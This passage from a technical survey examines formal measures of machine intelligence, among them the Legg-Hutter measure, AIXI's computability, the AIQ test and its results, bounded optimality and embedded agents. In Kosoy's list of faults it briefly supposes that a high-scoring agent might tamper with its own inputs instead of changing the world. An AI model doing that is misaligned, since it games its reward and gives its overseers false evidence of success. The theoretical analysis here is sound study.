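One could instead require short translators to and from a trusted machine. But the trusted machine must still be chosen, and a rigged machine can easily pass this test. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs only 7 extra bits to run programs for the ordinary one. The length of the reverse translator depends mainly on the description lengths of the ordinary machine, π and ε, and a simple dogma such as "always press left" adds very little. Requiring symmetry between reward and punishment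 does not single out a machine either, because Alexander and Hutter's keywords can be added to any machine, rigged or not.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) is less optimistic than Legg and Hutter about weak agents. It holds that AIXI would score highly on any machine if agents could first train on sample environments, but that for more limited agents the choice matters. On a machine resembling the programming language Prolog, for instance, environments with logical rules would have short programs and count for more. (The paper's own test, AIQ, uses a very simple machine.)

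Training would remove the problem in some of the rigged examples, because an agent whose first action sent it to hell in one sample could choose differently in the next. But training would not help an AIXI whose dogmatic prior also covered the training, because it would never try the alternative as long as following the policy favored by its prior kept yielding reward.

### A hierarchy in place of a sum

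Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* replaces the weighted sum with a hierarchy of environments. An agent plays a guessing game against programs called evaders. In each round, the agent and the evader choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and the agent wins if the digits match. The agent passes an evader if it wins every round from some point on. Level m contains all evaders whose running time eventually stays below a limit f_m, and the limits rise with m. The agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it passes every evader.

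This reverses the emphasis on easy environments and gives agents time to learn. The scale has, for practical purposes, no upper limit. For every level, some agent reaches it by simulating possible evaders and discarding those that the evidence contradicts. Any agent whose running time has a bound of the same general kind as the f_m has a finite score.

Hibbard's measure replaces the reference machine's weights with another arbitrary choice, the list of functions that sets the limits. He recommends reordering this list so that slowly growing functions come first, to distinguish between agents of low intelligence. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) call his method of measuring growth "somewhat arbitrary" and derive rival measures from other methods. They also prove that, on any reasonable model of computation, no program can always tell which of two agents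 has the higher score. They accept that an agent might be poor at the guessing game but very intelligent otherwise.

Hibbard's finite version has a less arbitrary scale, since level m contains the evaders with at most m states. Level 1 has four distinct strategies: always 0, always 1, repeat the agent's last digit, and flip the agent's last digit. An agent that understands all four but makes a mistake once every thousand rounds never reaches a point after which it always wins, so it scores 0, the same as an agent that always guesses 0. Under this definition, every persistently noisy agent scores 0. Hibbard suggests that agents might instead pass by winning some fixed share of rounds.

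### Environments as voters

Alexander compares two agents by holding an election instead of giving each a numerical score. Each environment votes for the agent that earned more reward in it, or for a tie. The size of the margin doesn't matter, because multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 would leave the task unchanged.

With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem leaves only dictatorships, in which one environment decides every comparison, if the voting rule is to respect unanimity and judge each pair of candidates independently of the others. With infinitely many voters there are other rules, and each corresponds to an ultrafilter. An ultrafilter is a list of winning coalitions, here sets of environments, that satisfies four conditions:

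- the empty set does not win;
- any set that contains a winning coalition also wins;
- the overlap of two winning coalitions wins;
- for any set of environments, either that set or its complement wins.

The ultrafilter is free if no single environment is a winning coalition by itself. Alexander ranks agent X above agent Y if the environments where X gets more reward than Y form a winning coalition. He proves that the ranking is transitive and that exactly one of three things is true for any X and Y: X is more intelligent than Y, less intelligent, or equally intelligent.

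Under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments can decide a comparison between agents. If each environment is counted once, removing the finitely many environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less would therefore not change any comparison. Simple environments no longer dominate the measure, but only because they have no influence on it. An agent could fail every task that anyone will ever write down and still rank above an agent that succeeds at all of them.

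The method also fails to reward breadth. Suppose one specialist does well in environments whose first observation is an even number, and another does well where it is odd. A team that looks at the first observation and then acts as the appropriate specialist does well in both kinds. Alexander proves that the team ranks equal to one of its members, because either the even environments or the odd ones form a winning coalition and the other environments do not affect the ranking.

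Alexander acknowledges that different electorates can rank the same agents differently, and he treats the ultrafilter as a parameter that absorbs all such arbitrary choices. Nobody can inspect this parameter, because logicians have proved that no one can exhibit a free ultrafilter. One agent ranks above another under every free ultrafilter only if it does better in all but finitely many environments.

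### Environments closer to the real world

Hibbard's 2008 paper ends with a more practical proposal, which is to define environments by programs in an ordinary programming language, with lower and upper limits on their length. The lower limit stops a few tiny programs from dominating. The upper limit makes the class finite, so the weights no longer have to shrink as programs get longer, and complex environments may even count for more than simple ones. Actions and observations would be numbers, which make it easier to define when one situation resembles another. People rely on such resemblances to cope with a world that never repeats itself exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* likewise recommends that any complex reference machine should resemble the structure of the real world.

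This reply seems the most useful for comparing agents that people might employ, because its bias is explicit and tied to something outside the measure. But it gives up part of what Legg and Hutter wanted, a scale that favoured no species, culture or habitat. It also leaves open the choice of language and length limits. A finite class of environments cannot separate agents beyond some level of ability. Hibbard later raised this objection to another finite test, proposed by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe.

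### Ranking two imperfect agents

A large enough lead does survive a change of machine. Suppose programs for the old machine need c₁ extra bits to run on the new one, and programs for the new machine need c₂ extra bits to run on the old. Each weight can then fall by a factor of at most 2^c₁ and rise by a factor of at most 2^c₂. If rewards are never negative, an agent is certain to stay ahead if its score was more than 2^(c₁+c₂) times its rival's. With translators of only ten bits each, this factor is about a million, so the guarantee is worthless for most pairs of agents. (The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy claims that her complexity-gap measure, which counts bits instead of adding up weights, changes only by a constant.)

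A ranking can be independent of the weights if the class of environments is narrow enough. In the coin game, the noisy player's slips are split evenly between the other two guesses, and the forgetful player expects the last toss to repeat. The noisy player does better in every version of the game in which each coin lands heads between one third and two thirds of the time, averaging 47.5 cents a round to 37.5 with fair coins and about 43 to 41 at the edges of the range. No choice of weights over these versions can reverse that order. If the class also includes coins that always land heads, the forgetful player wins a dollar in every round of that game after the first and the noisy player averages 5 cents, so the ranking depends on the weights again.

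## What can be computed, and what tests have measured

No program can compute Υ, so agreeing on a reference machine would not be enough to give an agent a score. The weights, the list of environments and the agent's total reward in each environment all pose problems that no program can solve in general.

The weights require K, the length of the shortest program for each environment, which no algorithm can compute in general. Running all programs in order of length until one produces the right output fails because some of the shorter programs run forever, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Any other method for computing K would lead to a contradiction. A program could use it to search for the first string with a complexity above a million bits and print that string. The program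 might be only a few thousand bits long, so the string's complexity would be a few thousand bits at most.

The list of environments has the same problem. No general method can check whether a program will compute forever instead of returning the next percept, or whether it will at some point give more than the allowed total reward of 1.

The agent's total reward is hard to determine because the interaction never ends. If rewards were discounted, an examiner could stop once the remaining ones were too small to matter. Υ does not discount rewards, so an environment that has given none for a million rounds may give all of its reward in the next.

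Estimates of Υ can still improve, because a longer search finds shorter programs and a longer interaction reveals more of the reward. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* therefore describes Υ as only asymptotically computable.

### Limit computability

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, hold that an ideal agent can guide practical research only if ordinary computers can at least approximate it. Their criterion is limit computability. A function f is limit computable if there is a program φ that takes an input x and a running time k, and whose answers approach f(x) as k grows:

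lim φ(x, k) = f(x) as k → ∞

One can stop φ at any time and take its current answer, which will be close to the right one if φ has run for long enough. The halting problem is limit computable. A program can simulate another program, answer "no" while the simulation runs, and switch to "yes" if it halts. It always settles on the right answer, but someone who sees "no" cannot know whether that answer is final. If a function is limit computable but not computable, no program can work out how long to wait for a given accuracy, because one could then compute the function by waiting that long.

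An ordinary computer could solve every limit-computable problem exactly if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. Even this computer could not solve some problems, such as determining whether a program will keep returning percepts forever, which requires a correct answer about infinitely many rounds at once.

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by the oracle they need. Problems at level Δ₁ are computable and need no oracle. Those at Δ₂ are limit computable and need at most a halting oracle. Each further level allows an oracle that solves the halting problem for the machines one level down.

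### Solomonoff's prior

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places several versions of Solomonoff's prior in this hierarchy. The basic version, M, gives each string x the probability that the reference machine's output starts with x when its program consists of random bits. One can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−ℓ whenever a program of ℓ bits finishes printing x.

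Predictions are harder to compute because the probability that y follows x is a ratio, M(xy)/M(x). The estimates of both terms keep rising, so the estimate of the ratio can go up or down. Leike and Hutter prove that these predictions are limit computable, but no program can approach them all from below or all from above.

M is not computable. If a program could compute it, another program could use it to generate a sequence, printing 0 whenever M gives the next bit more than an even chance of being 1, and printing 1 otherwise. M would then give the first t bits a probability of at most 2^−t. But the sequence would be computable, so M would also have to give those bits at least some fixed positive probability, however large t became. This is a contradiction, because 2^−t eventually falls below any fixed positive number.

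M includes programs that print a few bits and then stall, so its probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1. Solomonoff rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, which keeps the prior limit computable. Removing the stalling programs instead requires knowing which programs print forever, and Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine on which the resulting prior is not limit computable.

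### AIXI and its near-optimal versions

A similar argument proves that AIXI is not computable on any reference machine. If it were, a computable environment could simulate AIXI, give a reward of 0 as long as the agent did what AIXI would do, and give a reward of 1 in every round after the first departure. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy. But the environment has a fixed positive weight in AIXI's prior and fits everything AIXI has seen, so the expected value of departing is always at least that weight. AIXI would eventually have to depart from its own policy, which is impossible.

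Two further difficulties place AIXI higher in the hierarchy. One is ties between actions. Suppose the estimated values of pressing left and pressing right agree to a hundred decimal places. More computation will eventually reveal any difference, but it can never confirm that the values are equal. An agent avoids this problem if it only has to be ε-optimal, meaning that its value is always within ε of the best possible. It can then take either action once the estimates are accurate enough.

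The other difficulty is that some of the environments AIXI considers may end. Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts rewards only in futures that last forever. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives a tiny reward and the environment then continues forever without any more. An agent that follows the original definition chooses the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter replace this definition with one that counts every reward the agent receives. The agent then chooses the reward of 1, and is also easier to approximate, because looking further ahead can only add to the rewards counted so far.

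The table gives the level that Leike and Hutter prove sufficient in each case.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its (computable) environment | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, original definition | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, every reward counted | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |

The near-optimal agent under the original definition is not always limit computable, since Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine on which no program can approximate it. They regard the agent in the last row, at Δ₂, as the limit-computable ideal they were looking for. Settling for near-optimality loses little, because ε can shrink towards zero as the interaction goes on.

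Limit computability does not remove AIXI's other faults. A near-optimal AIXI with a dogmatic prior will still avoid actions that it wrongly believes lead to hell. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp addresses this by also exploring to gain knowledge, and its value approaches the optimum when averaged over time. Leike and Hutter construct a version of BayesExp that is also limit computable. These results place no limit on computing time, so they do not cover agents that must act by a deadline.

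### Estimating Υ by sampling

Shane Legg and Joel Veness turned Υ into a test that runs on ordinary computers, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Instead of computing the weight of each environment, they draw programs at random. If coin tosses decide each bit, a program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so short programs automatically appear more often. The agent interacts once with each of N sampled programs p₁, p₂, …, and its score is the average of the rewards:

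Υ̂(π) = (1/N) · Σ V̂(π, pᵢ)

Here V̂ is the undiscounted reward from a single trial of fixed length. Every program that computes an environment adds to that environment's chance of appearing, whereas Υ counts only the shortest program. Legg and Veness accept this difference because finding the shortest program takes an enormous amount of computation. In the C-test, an earlier test that graded sequence puzzles by complexity, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running over two trillion programs.

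The reference machine runs a version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. They move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number in a cell, read input, write output, and start or end a loop. Almost any string of these symbols is a valid program, so programs are easy to sample. In each round, the program's input tape holds the agent's latest actions. The first symbol the program writes is the reward, scaled to between −100 and +100, and the next is the observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can behave randomly.

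Many random programs are useless as environments. Legg and Veness delete code that does nothing, such as a plus followed by a minus, and discard programs that lack an instruction to read or to write. They also discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round, even if it would eventually have halted. About 90% of programs stay within the limit. The limit avoids the halting problem but changes the measure, because an environment that needs 1,001 steps for some round has a positive weight in Υ and none in AIQ.

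One additional bit determines whether the sign of every reward is reversed, as the keywords do on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machines. An agent that acts at random therefore has an expected score of 0.

### Reducing the noise

Halving the error of a random sample takes four times as many programs, and some agents need a long time for each. Legg and Veness therefore used several techniques to get more precision from the same amount of computation.

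They grouped the programs by length and by the symbols they contain, and sampled most heavily from the groups that contributed most to the uncertainty. They then weighted each group's average by its known probability, so the uneven sampling did not bias the score. This gave about a fourfold speed-up. In a test of one agent, programs with ten symbols or fewer fell from almost 40% of the sample to 20%, and sampling shifted to programs of 20 to 40 symbols.

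To compare two agents, Legg and Veness gave both the same programs, so that neither could benefit from an easier sample. The variance of the difference between their scores is

Var(Υ̂₂ − Υ̂₁) = Var(Υ̂₂) + Var(Υ̂₁) − 2 Cov(Υ̂₂, Υ̂₁)

where the covariance is large if both agents find the same programs easy. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2 points. With separate samples, the difference has a standard error of 2.8 points. With a shared sample and a correlation of 0.9, it is only 0.9 points.

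They also ran every program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent's good luck in one run tended to cancel its bad luck in the other. Except for the random agent, this usually sped up testing by a factor of less than 1.5.

### What AIQ has measured

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent in 2011. Random chooses actions at random. Freq ignores its observations and usually takes the action with the best average reward so far. Q(0) uses Q-learning, a method from 1989 that keeps a table of the future reward it expects from each action in each situation. Q(λ) also credits earlier actions when a reward arrives, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI, the most elaborate, approximates AIXI by learning a limited model of the environment and simulating random futures in it.

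With trials of 100,000 rounds and five possible symbols per cell, Random scored 0 and the other agents ranked above it in the expected order, from lowest to highest: Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. Each agent except MC-AIXI faced 10,000 sampled programs. The intelligence ranking depended on trial length. In shorter trials, all the learners scored lower and MC-AIXI lost first place, while the others kept their order. MC-AIXI's model took longer to learn, and attempts to make it score as well in short trials failed.

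Legg and Veness also varied the power of MC-AIXI. Simulating more futures consistently raised its score. Letting it consider more of the recent past helped up to a depth of about eight, although the error bars were too wide to be sure that the gains stopped there.

The ranking of the agents stayed the same when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols, the size of the observations, the order of reward and observation on the tape, and the computation limit. This is some evidence that a different reference machine would not reorder the agents. But these were small changes to one machine, and Legg and Veness call their result a single data point.

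Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiments. The results for Freq and the three Q-learning agents matched the originals well, but those for MC-AIXI did not. Changing the number of observations again made no qualitative difference, but changing the number of actions had some effect, contrary to the original report. Vadinský considers the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings, and notes that agents with many parameters need an extensive search for good values. The top of the 2011 ranking is therefore its least secure part, since MC-AIXI was also the agent whose rank depended on trial length.

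Vadinský also found only small differences between agents, and suspected that the test was not complex enough. Later results fit this suspicion. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tested two methods that train neural networks, Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). Given enough training, both reached about the same maximum score as classical Q-learning. After short training, the scores differed greatly. VPG and PPO started lower than Q-learning, and PPO improved faster than VPG. Vadinský and Zeman conclude that AIQ is a useful test. It does seem useful for comparing how fast agents learn, but it may miss much of what PPO can do, since PPO dates from 2017 and did no better in the end than a method from 1989. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning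 in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, extended the work to deep Q-learning, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network.

### A test that adapts to its subject

AIQ gives every agent the same mixture of easy and hard programs. For any particular agent, many of these are far too easy or far too hard to reveal much about its ability. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed a test that adapts the complexity of its environments to the examinee, as some modern psychological tests do with their questions. Complex environments count for more in this test than in Υ, and a capable agent does not have to spend most of the test on trivial ones.

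They call it an anytime test because the examiner can stop whenever he likes and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. They wanted it to work for people, animals and machines, whether inept or brilliant, very slow or very fast, so time has to be part of the measurement. They also define some versions that ignore time and others that are not anytime.

The environments in a short test must meet stricter conditions than those in an infinite sum. They must respond immediately, since the examiner cannot wait a million rounds for a reward. They must also be balanced, so that an agent acting at random has an expected reward of 0. Otherwise an agent could score well merely because the sample contained environments where rewards are easy to get. Hernández-Orallo later designed a class of balanced environments that also excludes heavens and hells, where the reward stays high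 or low whatever the agent does and the rest of the session is therefore useless as a measurement.

### Humans and Q-learning on one scale

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues used these environments to test 20 people and a Q-learning program. The subject moves between randomly connected cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, leave positive and negative rewards respectively in the cells they visit, and each repeats a fixed sequence of moves. The subject can see everything but has to work out which character is which and where Good will go next.

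A test consisted of seven exercises, with three cells in the first and nine in the last. Each exercise lasted 20 to 80 moves. The whole test had 350 moves, which would take a person a little over 20 minutes at four seconds a move. The difficulty did not adapt to the subject, and speed did not count. The human subjects were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull could have identified Evil. The program received the same information in the form of a description of the cells' contents.

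On a scale from −1 to 1, where random behaviour averages 0, Q-learning scored 0.259 and the people scored 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.506), and neither score changed significantly as the number of cells grew. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also estimated the complexity of each exercise by compressing the sequence of moves that Good and Evil followed. Rewards fell as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.257 for the people and −0.444 for Q-learning.

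The conditions favoured the program in some ways. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tried 400 combinations of its two main parameters on environments of this type and kept the best. The people had no such preparation, although unlike the program they could carry over what they learned from one exercise to the next. With only 20 people, the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that the two groups are equally good. But if the test measured general intelligence, we would expect people to win easily, even under these conditions.

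Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also took the near-tie as evidence against the test, because they do not consider Q-learning very intelligent. IQ tests had a similar problem in 2003, when a relatively simple program scored well on them. A test that ranks both people and machines sensibly within their own groups may still be unable to place them on one scale.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspect that the main fault is how the test chooses its environments. A universal distribution favours very simple patterns, and even its complex environments rarely offer rich interaction. Good and Evil, for instance, never react to what the subject does. They would give more weight to environments where subjects can build on earlier knowledge, deal with others and face opponents that respond. Legg and Veness suggest more narrowly that the random patterns in this experiment suit algorithms better than people.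 They also object that the experiment's environments did not come from programs on a universal machine, so the result is less direct evidence against Υ than against this simplified test.

Both explanations rely on a prior judgement that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. Checking a test against such a judgement is reasonable when the answer is obvious, and Legg and Veness do something similar when they count the expected ranking of their agents as evidence for AIQ. But this check doesn't help with an unfamiliar agent, because nobody knows what its score should be. Like Υ, the score also assumes that every participant was trying to collect reward.

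## Measures that charge an agent for its resources

Υ depends on an agent's actions and the rewards that follow them, but not on the work of choosing the actions. Three agents that would take the same action after every possible history have the same Υ, even if one looks up each action in an infinite table, one computes it in a second with a compact program, and one has to consult a halting oracle.

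The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle used machines like the first one to attack the Turing test, since a large enough table of answers could pass it without any "real intelligence". Legg and Hutter note that this objection applies to any test that considers only external behaviour. It does not trouble them, because they care about how well an agent performs, not how it works inside.

Legg and Hutter also consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to mention limited resources in a definition of intelligence. If the limits are unavoidable, every agent is subject to them anyway. If a new kind of computer removed them, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. They treat intelligence per unit of computation as a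 separate quantity, though an important one for AI research.

The rat is a good argument, but the claim that limits are superfluous is weaker. Two agents subject to the same physics may take a second and a century to choose the same move, and in the interaction loop the environment waits for both. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an example where this matters. Suppose AIXI receives a message encrypted with RSA, along with the public key. A short program can recover the message by factoring a large number in the key, so AIXI has very little to learn. The program would take impossibly long to run, but that doesn't count against AIXI. Υ rewards agents for learning from few observations, however much computation they use.

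### Five faults

*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* (Kosoy, 2013) lists five problems with the Legg-Hutter measure, and the list is useful for checking the proposed fixes.

- Efficiency: the agent may use unlimited computation, or even follow an uncomputable rule.
- Duality: the agent is not part of the world it acts in, so nothing that happens there can damage it. Kosoy also calls this the anvil problem. An agent that believed its computer to be unbreakable would see no harm in dropping an anvil on it.
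- Ontology: utility depends on the agent's actions and observations and not on the state of the world. A high-scoring agent might therefore tamper with its own inputs instead of changing anything outside.
- Degeneracy: once any utility function is allowed, some of them make very simple agents optimal, so a perfect score need not indicate intelligence.
- Verifiability: natural selection produced intelligent animals with limited resources, so it must be possible to measure intelligence with limited resources. But a program drawn from the Solomonoff prior may take so long to run that no feasible test could include it.

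### The best program for a given machine

The first repair, which predates Υ, came from Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They objected that AI research had taken perfect rationality as its ideal, although no real agent can compute the best action in time. A weaker ideal, which they call calculative rationality, requires only that the agent eventually find the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program can meet this standard even if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move.

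They proposed to look for the best program instead of the best action. A machine M runs the agent's program for a fixed amount of time per step. If the program has not reached a decision, the agent does nothing in that step, or repeats its last action, and the world moves on. The score of a program l is

V(l, M) = Σ p(E) · U(l, M, E)

where p(E) is the probability of environment E, and U(l, M, E) is the utility of the course of events that results when M runs l there. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher score.

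One can write a chess program for a personal computer that searches every line of play to the end and picks the best move, but in a tournament it will lose on time. Perfect tournament play includes moving before the clock runs out, so this program does not implement it. An eight-megabyte computer has about 67 million bits of memory, so it can hold at most 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of them has the best expected result under tournament conditions, and that program is bounded-optimal even though it sometimes plays bad moves.

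This definition separates the three agents that have equal Υ. The endless table does not fit in any memory, and no program for M can replace the oracle, so only the compact program remains.

Russell and Subramanian wanted to define an ideal, but their formula also ranks imperfect programs. In the simplest case, each second of computation costs a fixed amount c, and a decision procedure of quality q that takes t seconds is worth

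q − c·t

In a made-up example, two programs sort letters by address. The accurate one sends 90% of letters to the right bin but takes 30 seconds for each, while the quick one manages 70% in 5 seconds. Without a penalty for computing time, the accurate program scores higher, 0.9 to 0.7. Subtracting 0.01 per second reverses the ranking, since the accurate program then scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.60 and the quick one 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65. The two tie at a penalty of 0.008 per second. On a machine ten times as fast, the accurate program leads again, 0.87 to 0.695, even with the 0.01 penalty, so the ranking depends on the machine as well as the task.

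A program's deadline may also come at a random time. It can then be better to run a quick procedure first and a slower one afterwards, so that some answer is available at any moment. Russell and Subramanian simulated a letter sorter with 40 possible neural networks, whose accuracy increased with running time. When letters arrived every ten seconds, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

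Strict bounded optimality is hard to prove for complex programs, so they also defined an asymptotic version. A program has this weaker property if, for some constant k, its worst-case result on a machine k times as fast is at least as good as any other program's on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. This distinguishes imperfect agents that have a sound design and only need faster hardware from those that would fall further and further behind on harder tasks, however large k is.

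Bounded optimality removes the efficiency fault. It also avoids the ontology fault, at least for the examiner, because Russell and Subramanian define utility over the states of the environment. The duality fault remains because nothing in the environment can damage M. Degeneracy also remains, since an empty program is bounded-optimal if utility is highest when the agent does nothing. Verifiability depends on the environments. The letter sorter is easy to simulate, but it is a single narrow task, and averaging over all computable environments would bring back the verifiability fault.

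### AIXItl

Hutter tried to keep the full range of environments and limit only the agent. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* first discusses a version of AIXI whose prior includes only environments that short, fast programs can compute. This agent is useless in practice. In chess, it is only sure to beat players who search the game tree by brute force in a reasonable time, and such players are very weak.

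AIXItl works differently. In every cycle, it runs all programs of up to l bits for up to t steps each, and takes the action that the best one recommends. The difficulty is to decide which program is best, because the expected reward of a program is itself uncomputable. Hutter therefore requires each program p to output a rating w along with its action, and to never overrate itself:

w ≤ V(p, ξ)

Here V(p, ξ) is the expected future reward of following p after the current history, under the universal mixture ξ. AIXItl works as follows.

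1. Before the interaction starts, it generates every string of a chosen length P and checks whether the string is a proof that some program never overrates itself. It keeps the programs that pass and discards any longer than l bits.
2. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far. A program that has not finished after t steps gets a rating of 0.
3. It takes the action recommended by the program with the highest rating, receives the next percept, and starts the next cycle.

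In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter states that this agent converges to the behaviour of AIXI as l, t and P grow. It needs computing time of order t·2^l per cycle, plus a set-up time of order P²·2^P to check the proofs. With l = 100, enough for about twelve characters of text, and a microsecond for each program, one cycle would take about 10²⁴ seconds, roughly three million times the age of the universe. The set-up typically takes much longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

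Hutter also defines a ranking of agents for AIXItl. He calls one program "effectively more or equally intelligent" than another if the rating it gives itself is at least as high after every history, and he proves that AIXItl ranks at least as high as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. But the ranking compares the ratings that programs can justify, which may not match how well they perform. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that some program might produce good actions quickly but need far too long to justify a high rating. Another might rate itself correctly but have no short proof that it does. The program with the highest rating can also change from cycle to cycle, which is a problem in the middle of a chess game, because it is hard to continue another program's plan.

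The ranking is therefore of little use for measuring agents that Hutter did not design for it, such as people or dogs, because they do not issue ratings with proofs attached. AIXItl is also not boundedly optimal on the machine that its competitors use. They need t steps per cycle and AIXItl needs 2^l times as many, so in a real-time environment it would still be computing its first action long after they had finished. Its finite computing time removes the most extreme form of the efficiency fault, but the other four faults remain.

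### Dividing by resources

Ben Goertzel introduced two measures in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), which he intended for people and practical AI systems. Such agents are general to some degree but specialise in particular environments and goals. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restates both. The first, pragmatic general intelligence, is

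Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · w(g, μ) · V(π, μ, g, T)

The examiner chooses the weight ν(μ) of each environment μ, and these weights need not come from the Solomonoff prior. A goal g is a function that assigns rewards to histories, and w(g, μ) is its weight in environment μ. V is the average total reward over a stretch of time T, and the sum includes only stretches that suit the goal. The agent receives the goal as an additional input, so it is not penalised for failing to guess what the examiner wants.

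The second measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides by the resources Q that the agent uses. Since Q may vary from run to run, each term is multiplied by the average of 1/Q:

Π_eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) · w(g, μ) · V(π, μ, g, T) · E[1/Q]

For simplicity, Goertzel combines time, memory and energy into a single number, Q. If Q is measured in seconds, the careful letter sorter scores 0.9/30 = 0.03 and the quick one 0.7/5 = 0.14. But a third program that guesses in a tenth of a second, and is right 10% of the time, scores 0.1/0.1 = 1. Subtracting a penalty of 0.01 per second instead would put it last, with 0.099. Division favours agents that do almost nothing, because a small reward divided by a tiny effort gives a high ratio. Under this formula, Legg and Hutter's rat would be more intelligent than the person.

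The formula also ignores whether the agent spent its time on the tasks it succeeded on. Suppose two agents each spend 1 second on half of their tasks and 100 seconds on the rest. If the first succeeds only on the 1-second tasks and the second only on the 100-second tasks, both have an average reward of 0.5 and an average 1/Q of 0.505. They get the same score, although the first agent wasted all of its long computations.

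Goertzel mentions an alternative that avoids division by treating low use of time, memory and energy as objectives alongside the goal. One agent then ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. This ranks a wasteful agent below an equally capable one that uses less, but it leaves all three letter sorters unranked, because each faster program is also less accurate.

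He also defines an agent's intellectual breadth as the entropy of the distribution of its efficient performance over contexts. Entropy is 0 if all of the performance comes from one context, and it rises as the performance spreads. In the earlier example with three environments, a specialist in the simplest one and a generalist that earned 4/7 of the reward everywhere both had a Υ of 0.50. But if they use equal resources, the specialist's breadth is 0 bits and the generalist's is about 1.4 bits.

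Of the faults Kosoy lists, Goertzel's second measure addresses efficiency, although the rate at which it trades performance against resources is questionable. Averaging over many goals makes degeneracy less serious, since a goal that rewards doing nothing affects the score only in proportion to its weight. An examiner could also make the score feasible to estimate by giving weight only to environments that take little computation to simulate. Both benefits depend on the weights, and the formula doesn't specify how to choose them. The problems of duality and ontology remain, because the agent is still outside the environment and its goals still concern histories.

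### Agents inside the world

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring set out to remove the separation between agent and environment. They started by merging Υ with bounded optimality. Here an agent has a fixed number of computing steps per round and a fixed number of bits for both its program and its memory. In each round it outputs an action and the program it will run in the next round. The agent can therefore rewrite itself within these limits, but the environment still can't change its program.

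Their next version stores the agent's program and memory in the environment. The agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines the actual one and may accept, corrupt or delete the proposal. Such an agent can predict that engineers will give it new sensors or that an accident will erase its memory, which AIXI cannot do even in principle.

This change creates a problem for any universal ranking, because an environment that can read an agent's code can discriminate against it. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run.

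In the final version, the environment also does the agent's computing. Separate actions and observations are then no longer necessary, since everything that passes between agent and world is a change in the world's state. Let π₁ be the agent's initial program and πₜ the contents of its part of the world at step t. The value of a history is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [hₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

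where ρ gives the probability of each possible πₜ, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights hₜ for the time steps add up to 1. The best agent is the initial program of at most l bits with the highest V(π₁). The limit l corresponds to the amount of code that programmers are willing to write, and without it the best program might be infinitely long. The formula needs no limit on computing time, because the agent gets only as much computation as the world provides.

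Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells that contains a particular pattern, its "heart". Small moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. Utility is 1 as long as the heart survives and 0 otherwise, so the score of an initial square is the expected, weighted share of time that its heart survives. To score well, the square may have to develop into something that detects and avoids gliders. If no glider ever comes, though, a stable pattern that computes nothing can score just as well.

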